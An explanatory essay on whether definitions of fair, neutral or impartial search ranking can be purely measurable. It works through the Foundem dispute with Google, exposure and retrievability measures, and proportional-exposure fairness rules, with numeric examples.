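# Why definitions of fair, neutral and impartial ranking need moral criteria from outside

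## What a ranking distributes and what a definition of fairness must supply

A ranking puts items in order, usually so that someone with little time can start with the most promising ones. Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, recruitment sites rank applicants and social networks rank posts. Whoever made or offers an item has a stake in the order, because people look mostly at the top of a list and items far down may go unseen. Since the early 2000s, scholars, website owners and regulators have argued about when such an order is fair, neutral or impartial. Many of them have looked for a definition based on something measurable, so that an auditor could check a ranking against it. These attempts raise the question of whether measurement alone can ever show that a ranking is unfair, or whether that also takes a judgement from outside about what ought to be.

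### Scores, positions and attention

A typical ranking system first scores every candidate item for relevance, an estimate of how well the item answers the query or suits the user. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses the standard probabilistic reading, in which a relevance of 0.77 means that 77% of the people who issue the query find the item relevant. The system then sorts the items by score, highest first. Specialists call this rule the Probability Ranking Principle, which dates back to the 1970s.

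Sorting by relevance maximizes a ranking's benefit to its users, if that benefit is the sum of each item's relevance times the attention its position attracts. Swapping a less relevant item with a more relevant one below it raises the sum by the difference in relevance times the difference in attention. Repeating such swaps until no such pair remains puts the list in order of relevance. The argument requires only that attention falls from each position to the next, so the best order does not depend on how fast it falls.

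It makes a great difference to the providers. Users tend to look at and click higher results more, whatever those results contain, a tendency that researchers call position bias. At any given position it equals the fraction of users who examine the item there. A common model sets the worth of position j at

v(j) = 1 / log2(1 + j)

First place is then worth 1, since log2(2) is 1. Second place is worth 0.63, third 0.50 and seventh 0.33. Researchers took the curve from discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for the quality of search results. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the scale, so each item's share of the total stays the same.

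An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from its positions. It is the sum, across all positions, of each position's worth times the probability that the system puts the item there. A page that is always third has an exposure of 0.50. The first position is worth 1 and the second 0.63, so if a system tosses a coin to decide which of two pages comes first and which second, each has an exposure of about 0.82. A system that varies its order can therefore spread exposure more evenly than any single list.

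All figures of this kind call for caution because they depend on a conventional logarithmic curve and on estimated relevance scores. Singh and Joachims point out that the curve can be replaced with values estimated from an experiment. The relevance scores often come from past clicks, so position bias can affect them too. People click what they see, so a page that starts low collects few clicks and can look less relevant than it is. Newer learning methods can correct for this.

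### Foundem and the demand for search neutrality

One well-known dispute over ranking concerns Foundem, a British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff started in 2005. Google changed its search algorithm on 26 June 2006, and the site fell from the top three results to the 70s, according to the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown's *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023). The drop affected every search except those for Foundem's own name. Yahoo and Microsoft kept ranking the site near the top, and in December 2008 a British television programme, *The Gadget Show*, named it the country's best comparison site. Google lifted the penalty at the end of 2009, and Foundem's traffic from Google reportedly rose about a hundredfold. Under the usual logarithmic model, position 75 gets 0.16 times the attention of first place, so moving from there to first should multiply attention by only about six. If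 the reported rise is roughly right, attention falls far more steeply beyond the first page than the model assumes.

By then the Raffs had turned their grievance into a principle, search neutrality, which they defined in October 2009 as the demand that relevance alone should determine results. A month later they complained to the European Commission. In *Antitrust* (2017), the Commission announced a €2.42 billion fine on Google for favouring its own comparison service. Foundem had also brought a separate claim for damages in the English High Court in 2012. The parties reached a confidential agreement, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Consent Order (Withdrawal)* (2026) dismissed the claim that July, with no finding on where Foundem should have ranked.

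People have disputed from the start what Foundem's 2006 fall in Google's rankings shows. Search Engine Land, in *Companies Ask Courts, Regulators To Restrain Google*, pointed readers to two analyses that blamed poor search optimisation, the craft of building pages that search engines rank well. *The Real Reason Foundem Foundered*, from a think tank called the International Center for Law & Economics, accused later press accounts of telling a David and Goliath story that got both the business and the law wrong. A 2009 post on the legal blog Balkinization anticipated a different defence, that Google could say entirely neutral practices had buried Foundem. The writer worried that outsiders could not check this because the practices were secret.

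In his 2011 book chapter *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, the law professor James Grimmelmann went further and attacked the comparison itself. He argued that search always involves guessing what different users want, while a regulator needs an objective standard. He answered the evidence from Yahoo in *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog, by saying that Yahoo had one opinion of Foundem and Google had another, and that Google's could equally well be called correct. The critics and the Raffs could agree on every position Foundem held and still disagree about what to compare those positions with.

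The Raffs saw part of this difficulty. In May 2012 they restated their principle in the Open Rights Group's *Would the Real Search Neutrality Please Stand Up*, writing that the pursuit of relevance should drive results, with no skewing for commercial gain. They granted that many queries have no "right" answer and that no two search engines will or should agree, but wrote that a genuine pursuit of relevance rules out "arbitrary discrimination". Every ranking discriminates, because it puts some pages above others, so the charge depends on what counts as "arbitrary". An investigator can measure how far Google's own services rose and how far their rivals fell, and may find emails that reveal a financial motive. To call the result arbitrary, the investigator also needs a view about which reasons for placing one page above another are acceptable.

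Grimmelmann later showed that such views lead to different judgments of the same placement. His column for Communications of the ACM, *What to Do About Google?*, considers Google's practice of listing its own flight search above a competitor's. Someone who regards a search engine as a conduit, like a telephone network, will see serious discrimination, while someone who regards it as an editor will find the placement no more scandalous than a newspaper promoting its own sports pages. Grimmelmann himself prefers to think of the search engine as an advisor, in which case the judgment depends on whether users find what they want.

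### Fairness, neutrality and partiality

"Fair", "neutral" and "impartial" mean different things, though people in this debate often use them interchangeably. Fairness concerns what the parties are owed, so a ranking is unfair to a provider if it denies the provider something it has a claim to. Neutrality concerns what influences the order, and on Phillips-Brown's account it requires that no value foreign to the system's aim plays a role. Partiality is favour shown to a particular party for a reason that should not count, as when Grimmelmann's hotel concierge recommends a restaurant because its chef slipped him cash.

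A ranking can be fair without being neutral. A search engine that refuses to return images of child abuse is not neutral, since such images are relevant to the people who look for them. But it favours nobody, and hardly anyone would call it unfair. Phillips-Brown also imagines a market of forty search engines, each with a share below 3%, some of which openly place their own products above more relevant pages. Those engines are not neutral, but they may still treat everyone fairly, because users and sellers can go elsewhere.

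A search engine can also be neutral without being fair. Suppose that two businesses are equally relevant, that one of them belongs to a disadvantaged group, and that breaking the tie in its favour would be fair. A search engine whose policy is to rank only by relevance would not do so.

Google may have treated Foundem unfairly without being partial. The 2006 update was ostensibly a measure against spam, and it targeted, among other things, pages with little original text. Price-comparison sites naturally have little original text. If that is the full explanation, nobody at Google favoured anyone over Foundem. Adam Raff has himself said something close to this, that collateral damage from complex algorithms is inevitable and that the fault lay in the lack of any procedure for appeal and timely relief. His complaint is about what Google owed to a business that depended on it, so evidence that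 Google had no improper motive does not answer it.

### Measuring and judging

An operational definition specifies what to measure, so that two people applying it reach the same verdict. For example, a teacher who offers up to ten marks for participation in a course of ten lessons could give one mark for each lesson in which a student spoke. Her two assistants would then both give seven marks to a student who spoke in seven lessons.

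A quiet student who did all the reading then complains that his grade is unfair. Recounting the ticks would not answer him, because he accepts the count. He objects to giving marks for speaking, so anyone who defends the rule has to justify it, perhaps by saying that discussion helps the rest of the class learn or that the course exists to train people in argument. That reason is an external normative criterion, a judgement about what ought to be that the measurement depends on but cannot supply.

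The teacher might try to build the reason into the rule by counting only remarks that helped the discussion. Her assistants would disagree about which remarks helped, so the rule would no longer be operational. She could repair it by counting only remarks that another student replied to. The assistants would agree again, but the quiet student could still ask why replies should earn marks.

Grimmelmann criticizes proposals for search neutrality on two grounds: "Some are too ill-defined to measure; others measure the wrong thing." A better operational definition would fix the first problem but not the second. To say that a test measures the wrong thing, a critic must already have a view of what the right thing is.

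The thesis that definitions of fair ranking need moral criteria from outside has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that any definition someone uses to condemn or approve a ranking relies on an outside value judgement. The strong version is that no useful descriptive definition exists.

Someone who accepts the weak thesis can still value measurement. An engineer who logs every provider's share of exposure could spot a fall like Foundem's within hours, and a publisher could use the same log to forecast its income, without either of them judging anyone. These uses are harder for the strong thesis to explain. Its defenders would have to show that the log reflected values from the start, for instance because somebody chose to total exposure by publisher, rather than by language or page age, in the belief that publishers matter.

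A purely descriptive definition would refute the weak thesis if it implied, without any further premise about what ought to be, that a ranking wrongs somebody. Even if the thesis is true, it does not make verdicts on rankings a matter of taste. The moral judgement that a definition borrows may be a good one that nearly everyone shares, but it still needs its own defence, which more data about the ranking will not provide.

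### Six pages for one query

A small example lets us compare definitions on the same facts. Six pages answer one query, four from large publishers and two from small ones. We assume that the relevance scores are accurate and that attention follows the logarithmic model. The search engine sorts by relevance.

| Position | Publisher | Relevance | Worth of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | 0.80 | 1.00 |
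| 2 | Large | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Large | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Large | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Small | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Small | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The small publishers have 1.51 of the 4.65 total relevance score, or 32.5%. Their two positions provide 0.74 of the 3.30 total exposure, or 22.5% using unrounded figures. On average, their pages are about 4% less relevant than the large publishers' pages and get 42% less exposure.

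In an example adapted from Singh and Joachims, an employer's query returns six applicants for a software job: three men with relevance from 0.80 to 0.78 and three women with relevance from 0.77 to 0.75. Singh and Joachims put the women's loss of exposure at 30%, roughly the gap in percentage points between the men's share (64.5%) and the women's (35.5%). Relative to the men, the women get 45% less exposure. Singh and Joachims think it reasonable to spread exposure more evenly here, even if this makes the ranking slightly less useful to employers. They do not think one definition of fairness will suit every use, and they would grant weaker rights to books in a library catalogue than to people looking for work.

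Sorting uses the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. If the small publishers' scores fell to 0.02 and 0.01, their two pages would still get 22.5% of the exposure. If their original scores instead rose by 0.06 each, to 0.82 and 0.81, the pages would take the first two places and 49.4% of the exposure. The shares also depend on the attention curve. If attention declined more steeply, with position j worth 1/j, the small publishers would get 15% in the original order.

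Anyone who says that the order in the table is unfair to the small publishers has to say what they get too little of, because exposure, clicks and income can be distributed differently. The critic also has to explain why the small publishers are owed more, and choose whether to compare the two groups or the six pages individually. The answer also depends on what the list is for and on the baseline used to judge "too little". The small publishers are ten percentage points short of their share of the relevance. They are nearly eleven points short of the third they would get if every page had an equal share. They have lost nothing compared with the order that serves users best.

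The large publishers can reply that the pages are ranked by relevance, and that no reader chose the query in order to support small publishers. The small publishers can answer that readers would hardly notice a change, since swapping the fourth and fifth pages would lower the total benefit to users by less than 0.02%. Both sides can accept every number in the table, but they disagree about whether relevance gives a page any claim to attention and, if it does, whether that claim is to a proportionate share or only to a position in order of relevance.

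## Whether equal access to content can be defined

The small publishers in that example might give up arguing about relevance and ask for equal access, so that every page has the same chance of reaching readers. An auditor would then have to decide what to count, because access has several stages. A page has to get into the search engine's index, appear where users can reach it, get noticed, get clicked and benefit its owner. Pages that are equal at one stage can be very unequal at the next.

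### Getting into the index

A search engine searches its index, a record of the pages it has collected, rather than the live web. A page missing from the index cannot appear in any result. An auditor can measure inclusion by sampling pages and checking how many the index contains.

In *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and some types of site, partly by design and partly by accident, and give others prominence at their expense. Their worry applies most clearly to ranking by links. Google's PageRank treats a link to a page as a vote for it and gives more weight to votes from pages that many others link to. An organisation with money can build a large site that attracts visitors and links. The links raise its position, which brings more visitors, some of whom add more links. A new site without links is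 hard to find, so few people link to it.

Introna and Nissenbaum thought this would narrow the web and betray the ideals that had won it support. They doubted that competition between search engines would help, because they expected it to produce results that pandered to mass tastes. They called for public oversight and for disclosure of how ranking works. A later Marxist critique, *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, goes further and concludes that search engines may be giving capital a way to operate on the web.

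Granka (2010) reassessed the original article ten years later in *The Politics of Search*, while working in user research at Google. She accepted that a handful of sites took most of the traffic, over 90% by one estimate. But she argued that total traffic mainly reflects what most people want to read, and that critics should treat each query as a separate market. Lesser-known outlets have a better chance in a search for "obama health care plan" than in one for "obama", which large sites may dominate. She also pointed out that rankings depend on the words on the page and what users click and read, as well as on links. More than 60% of searchers, she added, used more than one search engine.

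Granka's best evidence against the idea that top sites stay on top comes from experiments in which researchers reversed the order of the results. Users took longer, clicked on lower results and were more likely to rephrase their query, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. This suggests that users can find a good page ranked tenth, but it is weaker evidence that they can find one ranked in the hundreds, since the eye-tracking studies she cites found that people scan three or four results on average. Granka also said that nobody had yet done the query-by-query research she called for, so in 2010 she was proposing a way to measure diversity and had not shown that search was diverse.

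*Does Google shape what we know?*, another reply to Introna and Nissenbaum, argues that search engines only channel attention, because the content comes from elsewhere. The owner of a site with no links to it could accept this and still object that search engines don't channel attention to the site.

Inclusion alone guarantees little. Foundem was still in Google's index while it languished in the 70s.

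### Retrievability and the Gini coefficient

Azzopardi and Vinay's *Retrievability* (2008) introduced a measure of how easily people can reach a document that is already in a collection. The auditor runs a large set of queries and computes a score for each document d:

r(d) = sum over queries q of o_q × f(k_dq, c)

Here k_dq is the document's rank for query q, and c is a cutoff, the lowest rank that still counts as within reach. In the simplest version, f is 1 if the document ranks at c or better and 0 otherwise. The weight o_q expresses how likely or important the query is. If every query has a weight of 1, r(d) is the number of queries that bring the document within reach. The measure takes little work to apply because nobody has to judge which documents are relevant.

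Researchers usually summarise the scores with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With N documents in order from the lowest score to the highest, and r_i as the score of the i-th, it is

G = sum over i of (2i − N − 1) × r_i, divided by (N × the total of all scores)

Suppose a collection has four documents, an auditor runs ten queries, and only first place counts. Document A comes first for six queries, B for two, and C and D for one each. In ascending order the scores are 1, 1, 2 and 6, and their multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is −3 − 1 + 2 + 18 = 16, the denominator is 4 × 10 = 40, and the Gini coefficient is 0.40.

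A coefficient of zero means that all documents have the same score. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures* (2023) describes a coefficient of one as total inequality, where one document has the entire total score. This is nearly correct for a large collection, but the maximum for N documents is (N − 1)/N, so the coefficient for four documents cannot exceed 0.75.

Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017), in *Algorithmic bias*, call this inequality "bias". In that technical sense, 0.40 is a distance from equal scores, and it is a criticism only if the documents ought to have had equal scores. There may be good reasons for unequal scores. *Studying Retrievability of Publications and Datasets in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2022) notes that some documents are relevant to more queries than others because they cover more topics. If A is a long encyclopedia article that best answers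 six of the ten queries, a flawless search engine would produce a Gini coefficient of 0.40.

A worse search engine can even produce a lower figure. An engine that returned nothing for six of the queries and ranked each document first for one of the other four would score zero, or perfect equality. No document would gain from the change, and A and B would lose. *Findability* (2023), which uses a related measure, guards against this by reporting average access alongside the Gini coefficient. An auditor with both numbers can see the loss, but still has to decide how much average access to give up for a given gain in equality.

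### Whose access the measure counts

The auditor in the example made several choices before computing anything. In the table, all ten rankings stay the same and only those choices change.

| Auditor's choice | Scores of A, B, C and D | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Ten queries of equal weight, first place only | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| The same, without five of A's six queries | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.15 |
| Weights by users: 100 for each of A's queries, 10 for each of the others | 600, 20, 10, 10 | 0.70 |
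| Weights by users: 1 for each of A's queries, 3 for each of B's, 6 for C's and D's | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Equal weights, first four places count | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

An exact score would require every query that anyone could ask, so auditors use a sample, which they either generate or take from a real search engine's logs. *T-Retrievability* (2025) uses more than 100,000 queries from Bing's logs. Logs record what people really look for, but they cover only the people who use that search engine and only the words those people thought to type.

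Deciding how much weight to give each query is a different problem. According to *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024), researchers usually weight all queries equally. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) instead weights each query by the number of users who issued it. Under equal weights, one person's question about a rare disease counts as much as a question that a million people ask about the weather. Weighting by users counts every searcher equally, but documents on rare diseases then hardly affect the result. Someone could defend either rule, but they would have to argue about whether minority interests deserve extra protection, which no one can determine from the query logs.

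The cutoff matters just as much. The 2023 work on content retrievability counts the first 100 results. At that cutoff, Foundem's fall would not have changed its score, while a cutoff of ten would have reduced it to zero. *T-Retrievability* replaces the sharp cutoff with a measure that depends on rank, although for practical reasons it still covers only the top 100. It also compares documents within groups of queries on related topics, so that a page no longer seems to be disadvantaged by the search engine merely because few people search for its subject. This correction is sensible if the aim is to find faults in the ranking, but it assumes that a page is not treated unfairly when it is rarely shown because its subject is unpopular, which a publisher of minority-language poetry might dispute.

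Newer methods that appear to do without queries can still depend on them. Many current systems represent queries and documents as vectors, long lists of numbers, and retrieve the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that the geometry of these vectors can be used to predict which people, places and things will be hard to retrieve, before anyone has searched for them. But the score it predicts still comes from test queries, which it derives from relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so the score depends on what Wikidata covers instead of on what a search log recorded.

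Even a perfect sample of subjects would leave out how people phrase their questions. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) tested five vector-based retrievers and one that matches words. All six ranked the answer to a health question lower when the question was in African American Language than when it was in White Mainstream English, and ranked documents higher when they matched the asker's politics. An audit that used only mainstream English could give a health page a high score even though many people who need it would have more trouble finding it. Retrievability measures equal access for documents, which is a separate goal from equal access for people.

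### Exposure, clicks and income

With a cutoff of 100, the first result and the hundredth have the same retrievability. Under the logarithmic model of attention, the hundredth position receives only 0.15 times as much attention as the first. Equalising exposure would remove that difference, but two pages that spend equal time in every position can still attract very different numbers of clicks, because one has a better title or a more popular subject.

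In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined the logs of a mobile news app from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The largest news category among the recommendations made up 37% of them, while the largest among the clicks made up 69%. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections rather than the recommendation lists. Of the clicks Park could compare with a recommendation list from the same day, only 11% were on articles in that list.

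Part of this gap arises because users click on fewer articles than they are recommended. Someone who gets sixty recommendations and clicks on three articles can click in at most three categories, however broad their interests. Park therefore drew random samples from each user's recommendations, with as many items as that user had clicks. Measured by entropy, a common measure of variety, the gap in category variety almost disappeared for users with at least ten clicks, and the gap in publisher variety was no longer reliable. Clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations among 251 users with fuller records, whose largest category had a share about seven percentage points higher in the clicks than in the matched recommendations.

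The corrected gap is a better guide than the larger one between 37% and 69%. It is only indirect evidence about equal exposure, because the app never gave all categories an equal share and its logs do not record which recommendations appeared on anyone's screen. Still, it gives reason to doubt that recommending categories evenly will lead people to read them evenly. A click is only a rough sign of attention, since it records that someone opened an article but not how much they read.

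A platform could try to equalise clicks directly. If readers click on one publisher's stories one time in ten and on another's one time in fifty, the second publisher would need five times the exposure to get as many clicks. The platform would then be compensating that publisher for readers' lack of interest in its stories. Grimmelmann's *Speech Engines* criticises theories of search that treat users as passive audiences, and a rule of equal clicks would invite the same criticism.

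Equalising providers' income raises further problems. Suppose two shops get the same number of visitors, but one sells to every twentieth visitor and the other to every sixtieth. To equalise their sales, a search engine would have to send three times as many people to the second shop, which almost all of them would leave without buying anything. It would also need to know each shop's sales, which it often does not. Many providers do not measure benefit in money. A charity may want donors, a campaigner may want votes and a health service may want fewer hospital visits, so an auditor would have to find a common unit before comparing their benefits.

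### Grimmelmann's eight principles

Grimmelmann is sceptical of search neutrality and also attacks the idea of equality. He sorted the proposals of search neutrality's supporters into eight principles. The blog The Technium reproduces seven of them in one line each. Under the eighth, manipulation, search engines should apply general rules and not promote or demote individual sites.

| Principle | Demand on the search engine | Grimmelmann's objection |
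|---|---|---|
| Equality | Do not differentiate among websites | Users come for the differentiation |
| Objectivity | Return only correct results | Users should choose what they see |
| Bias | Do not distort the information landscape | This again assumes a correct set of results |
| Traffic | Do not cut off sites that depend on visitors | The stated aim was to protect users |
| Relevance | Maximise users' satisfaction | Too vague for regulators to enforce |
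| Self-interest | Do not trade on your own account | Established law handles this better |
| Transparency | Disclose the algorithm | Spammers and competitors would exploit it |
| Manipulation | Do not adjust the rank of single sites | Loopholes would stay open for longer |

Matt Cutts, a Google employee, recommended the chapter in a post on his personal blog, *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. A reader objected under the post that defining the principles one by one makes each easier to refute, and that the real dispute is about Google favouring its own services. The objection has some force on transparency. *Dilemmas of Domination* (2009), a post on Balkinization, argued that Google should disclose how its commercial relationships affect ranking, so that regulators could spot hidden advertising. Such a disclosure need not show spammers how to manipulate rankings. Granka, who opposes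 publishing whole algorithms for much the same reasons as Grimmelmann, accepts that partial disclosure could help catch paid results.

Regrouping the principles does not make equality a workable standard, though. Grimmelmann writes, "Of course Google differentiates among sites—that's why we use it." A search engine that did not differentiate could give every page the same exposure only by shuffling them, and readers could then learn nothing about a page from its position.

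How much users would lose from a random order depends on how much the pages differ in relevance. Shuffling the six pages in the earlier example, whose relevance runs from 0.80 to 0.75, would lower the total benefit to users by about 0.8%. If a million pages contain the words of a query and only ten are useful, a random list of ten would include one of the useful pages about once in 10,000 searches. Grimmelmann is clearly right about the second case, but in the first his argument allows a good deal of equality with little loss to users.

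### Equality over many searches

A defender of equal access can also drop the demand that each list be equal and ask only for equality across all queries. If each of the four documents in the Gini example were the best answer to a quarter of the queries, ranking strictly by relevance would produce lists that were useful but individually unequal, and would still give all four documents the same retrievability overall.

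That result depends on how relevance is distributed across the queries. If A is the best answer to six of the ten, equal shares of first place would give each document 2.5, so A would lose 3.5 of its six. In 35% of searches, the top result would then not be the best answer. A provider can also have a high total while rarely appearing in the searches that matter most to it. A clinic that always comes first for its own name but never appears for the treatment it offers may have an excellent average and still get no new patients.

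Some researchers have proposed adding a little randomness to each ranking. Granka mentions Pandey and colleagues (2005) and Diaz (2009), and dismisses the forced inclusion of random lower results as diversity for its own sake. A better argument for including them is that showing a few low-ranked pages at random can reveal whether position bias has made them look less relevant than they are. Users would get slightly worse results now and might get better rankings later. However, this argument is based on users' interests, and it would not justify further randomness once the search engine had enough data.

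Adding a small amount of randomness to a ranking does very little to equalise access. Suppose a search engine fills tenth place with a random pick from 1,000 lower-ranked pages, and nobody looks beyond the tenth result. If first place is worth 1 and tenth place 0.29, each of those pages gets an average exposure of 0.00029 per search, and the page in first place still gets about 3,500 times as much. Ordering all the results at random would close that gap, but if a million pages matched the query, each would appear in the top ten once in 100,000 searches on average, and few providers would consider that access.

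### Spam and duplicates

Equal access would also extend to pages that almost nobody wants to read. Grimmelmann asks readers to imagine an inbox without a spam filter, with a thousand pieces of junk for every email they want. A rule that gave every page equal exposure would fill search results with junk in much the same way, and would encourage people to produce more of it.

Suppose a search engine gives every page equal exposure, and ten publishers have one page each, so each gets 10% of the exposure. One publisher then posts 90 copies of its page. It owns 91 of the 100 pages and gets 91% of the exposure, although it has written nothing new. The search engine could give equal shares to publishers instead of pages, but then the same person could register 90 companies.

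A definition of equal access could instead make copies share a single entitlement, but it would then need a rule about what counts as a copy. Granka observes that many results for "diabetes treatment" repeat information from higher results, and she suggests measuring what the eleventh result adds to the first ten. By that test, a doctor who carefully explains the standard treatment on her own small site adds about as little as a spammer who has scrambled the text of a hospital's page. Most people would still want to treat the two differently. The doctor's honest work is a reason to give her a stronger claim to attention than the spammer, but that reason does not follow from equality alone.

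## Merit as the claim to a higher place

People who think the doctor deserves more attention than the spammer are appealing to merit, which is whatever gives an item or its provider a claim to exposure. Most computer scientists who work on fair ranking measure merit by relevance. In their view, sorting by relevance puts the right pages at the top but gives them too much exposure, so a search engine should share out exposure in proportion to relevance. Junk would then get little, and two almost equally relevant pages would get almost the same amount.

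### Three rules for sharing exposure

Singh and Joachims set out the standard framework in 2018. Their search engine uses a probabilistic ranking, which picks at random from several possible orders. A grid of probabilities gives the chance that each page appears in each position. The chances for each page add up to 1, and so do the chances for each position, because every page gets one position and every position gets one page. Each page's exposure and the benefit to users are both weighted sums over the grid, so linear programming, a standard technique, can find the grid that serves users best while satisfying a given rule about exposure. A last step turns the grid into a lottery over ordinary lists, with at most 26 lists for six pages. Singh and Joachims prefer to show the same person the same list each time, so that results don't change when someone repeats a search.

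They try out three rules for comparing two groups of pages, with names borrowed from research on fairness in machine learning. Equal exposure, or "demographic parity", requires both groups to have the same average exposure. Proportional exposure, or "disparate treatment", requires the same ratio of exposure to relevance:

Exposure(small) / Relevance(small) = Exposure(large) / Relevance(large)

Proportional clicks, or "disparate impact", has the same form but uses clicks instead of exposure. A page's expected clicks equal its exposure times its relevance.

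When the search engine sorts the six pages from the earlier example by relevance, the large publishers get 1.66 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the small ones. The table shows the small publishers' share when the search engine follows each rule while keeping the results as useful to users as possible.

| Rule | Small publishers' share of exposure | Loss of benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
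| Sort by relevance | 22.5% | None |
| Equal exposure | 33.3% | 0.4% |
| Proportional exposure | 32.5% | 0.3% |
| Proportional clicks | 33.4% | 0.4% |

To achieve proportional exposure, the search engine would put the small publishers' pages second and fourth in about 97% of searches and first and third in the rest. Much of the loss would fall on the page with a relevance of 0.77, which would drop from fourth place to last, behind two less relevant pages. Its owner could well object to comparing groups instead of pages.

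Despite its name, the proportional clicks rule works more like equal exposure than proportional exposure. If clicks are exposure times relevance, dividing them by relevance leaves only exposure. For single pages, the rule therefore gives every page the same exposure, however relevant it is. Singh and Joachims notice this and doubt that the rule makes sense for individuals, since it would require a random order.

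The three rules nearly agree here only because the relevance scores are so close. If the small publishers' scores were 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still give them a third of the total, and users would lose 13.5% of their benefit. Proportional exposure would entitle them to less than 1%, which is impossible because even the last two places carry 22.5%. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (Singh and Joachims, 2019), by the same researchers, deals with this by making the rule one-sided. The rule forbids giving a more relevant page more exposure per unit of merit than a less relevant one, but it allows the less relevant page more than its proportional share when even the lowest places carry more exposure than that.

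The rules can also conflict when applied to a real list. Singh and Joachims tested them on 25 news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance came close to proportional exposure without any correction, but it fell well short of proportional clicks. It also placed the first article from one source fifth, while equal exposure moved that source up to first or second. An auditor who had measured everything about this list would still need a reason to prefer one rule before calling the list fair or unfair.

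Even someone who has settled on proportional exposure must decide how merit grows with relevance. The 2019 paper allows merit to be relevance itself, its square or its square root, "depending on the application". Suppose 80% of users find one page relevant and 20% find another relevant. The first page then has four times the merit of the second if merit equals relevance, sixteen times if it is the square and twice if it is the square root. All three versions give more merit to the more relevant page, so the principle that merit should follow relevance doesn't determine which to use.

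### Evening out attention over many searches

A system can also use a series of fixed lists in place of a lottery. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, add up the attention and the relevance of each item over many rankings and require the ratio between the two totals to be the same for every item. Specialists call this amortized fairness, because an item that gets too little attention today can be paid back later. The shortfall or excess across the whole system is

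Unfairness = sum over items i of |A(i) − R(i)|

where A(i) is the item's total share of attention and R(i) its total share of relevance.

In the six-page example, the top page is due 17.2% of the attention and the bottom page 16.1%. After one search in order of relevance, the top page has had 30.3% and the bottom page 10.8%. The simplest method puts the pages furthest below their due share first, so the second search would list them in reverse order. Users would lose about 1.6% of their benefit in that search. Biega and colleagues also offer a version that finds the order that most reduces unfairness while keeping quality at or above a set level, such as 80% of that of the best possible ranking.

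If the search engine continued until every page's exposure was exactly proportional to its relevance, users would lose 0.7% on average, almost as much as the 0.8% they would lose if the pages were shuffled at random. Because the pages' relevance scores are so close, proportional exposure is nearly the same as equal exposure.

The researchers tested their method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. In one set of tests, they assumed that the listing in first place got all the attention. Sorting by rating made unfairness grow steadily, because the same listing always came first. Without a floor on quality, the new method brought unfairness back close to zero each time every listing had had a turn in first place, which took 3,944 searches in Boston. This worked well partly because Airbnb ratings cluster near the maximum, so nearly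 all listings were due about the same amount of attention. In an artificial dataset where relevance fell off exponentially, a quality floor of 50% or more left the order by relevance unchanged.

Biega and colleagues call their standard a "translational normative claim", taken from the principle of equity in psychology and economics, which says that people's rewards should be proportional to what they put in. They recommend equal attention instead when the relevance scores may be biased and nobody can confidently correct them, or when there is no query, as in a list of election candidates. They note that adding up attention by company instead of by item would give large organisations more exposure, and write that "deciding whether this effect is fair is a policy issue".

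Their method treats all attention as welcome, but some of it is unwelcome. Suppose two dentists are equally relevant to the queries "best dentist" and "worst dentist". If one always comes first for "best" and the other always comes first for "worst", they receive equal attention in total, and the method finds no unfairness. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply attention by a score for how positive or negative the query is. They tested this on artificial data, doctors' profiles and a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that ignoring the tone of the query often made rankings look fairer than they were. Their correction is an improvement, but somebody has to judge which queries harm the people ranked. In their tests, people labelled the queries about doctors by hand, and a program trained to recognise sentiment scored those for Wikipedia.

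### Whether to correct the relevance scores

Now suppose that some of the six relevance scores in the example are inaccurate. The search engine estimates relevance from links and clicks, which understate the relevance of the small publishers' pages by 0.10 because fewer people have heard of these publishers. The corrected scores for their pages are 0.86 and 0.85.

| Method | Small publishers' share with the original scores | With the corrected scores |
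|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 22.5% | 49.4% |
| Proportional exposure | 32.5% | 35.3% |

When results are sorted by relevance, a small change in the scores more than doubles the small publishers' share. Under proportional exposure, the same change raises their share by less than three percentage points, so modest errors in the scores do much less damage. But someone still has to decide whether to correct the scores, and neither method settles that.

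Experiments can settle part of the question by showing how much of the gap comes from position bias. Most people would accept a correction for that bias, since a page's position is not evidence of its quality.

Suppose that the gap of 0.10 remains when the pages appear in the same position and disappears when the search engine hides the publishers' names. One in ten readers evidently passes over a useful page because the name is unfamiliar. A small publisher would call that a prejudice that the search engine should remove. A large publisher could reply that its name is familiar because it has been reliable for years, so readers are sensible to look for it. Both accept the experiment's result but disagree about whether a reputation should count towards a page's merit. A larger experiment would not settle this, because it would only measure the effect of the name more precisely.

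The same problem appears in Singh and Joachims's example of six job applicants, where the men's relevance averages 0.03 higher than the women's. They point out in a footnote that such a small gap could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women, but they set that bias aside. If bias is the cause, proportional exposure prevents the ranking from magnifying it but still passes it on. An accurate record of what employers want would include the preferences of that 3%, so anyone who removes them is no longer just measuring relevance.

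### Five conditions for relevance

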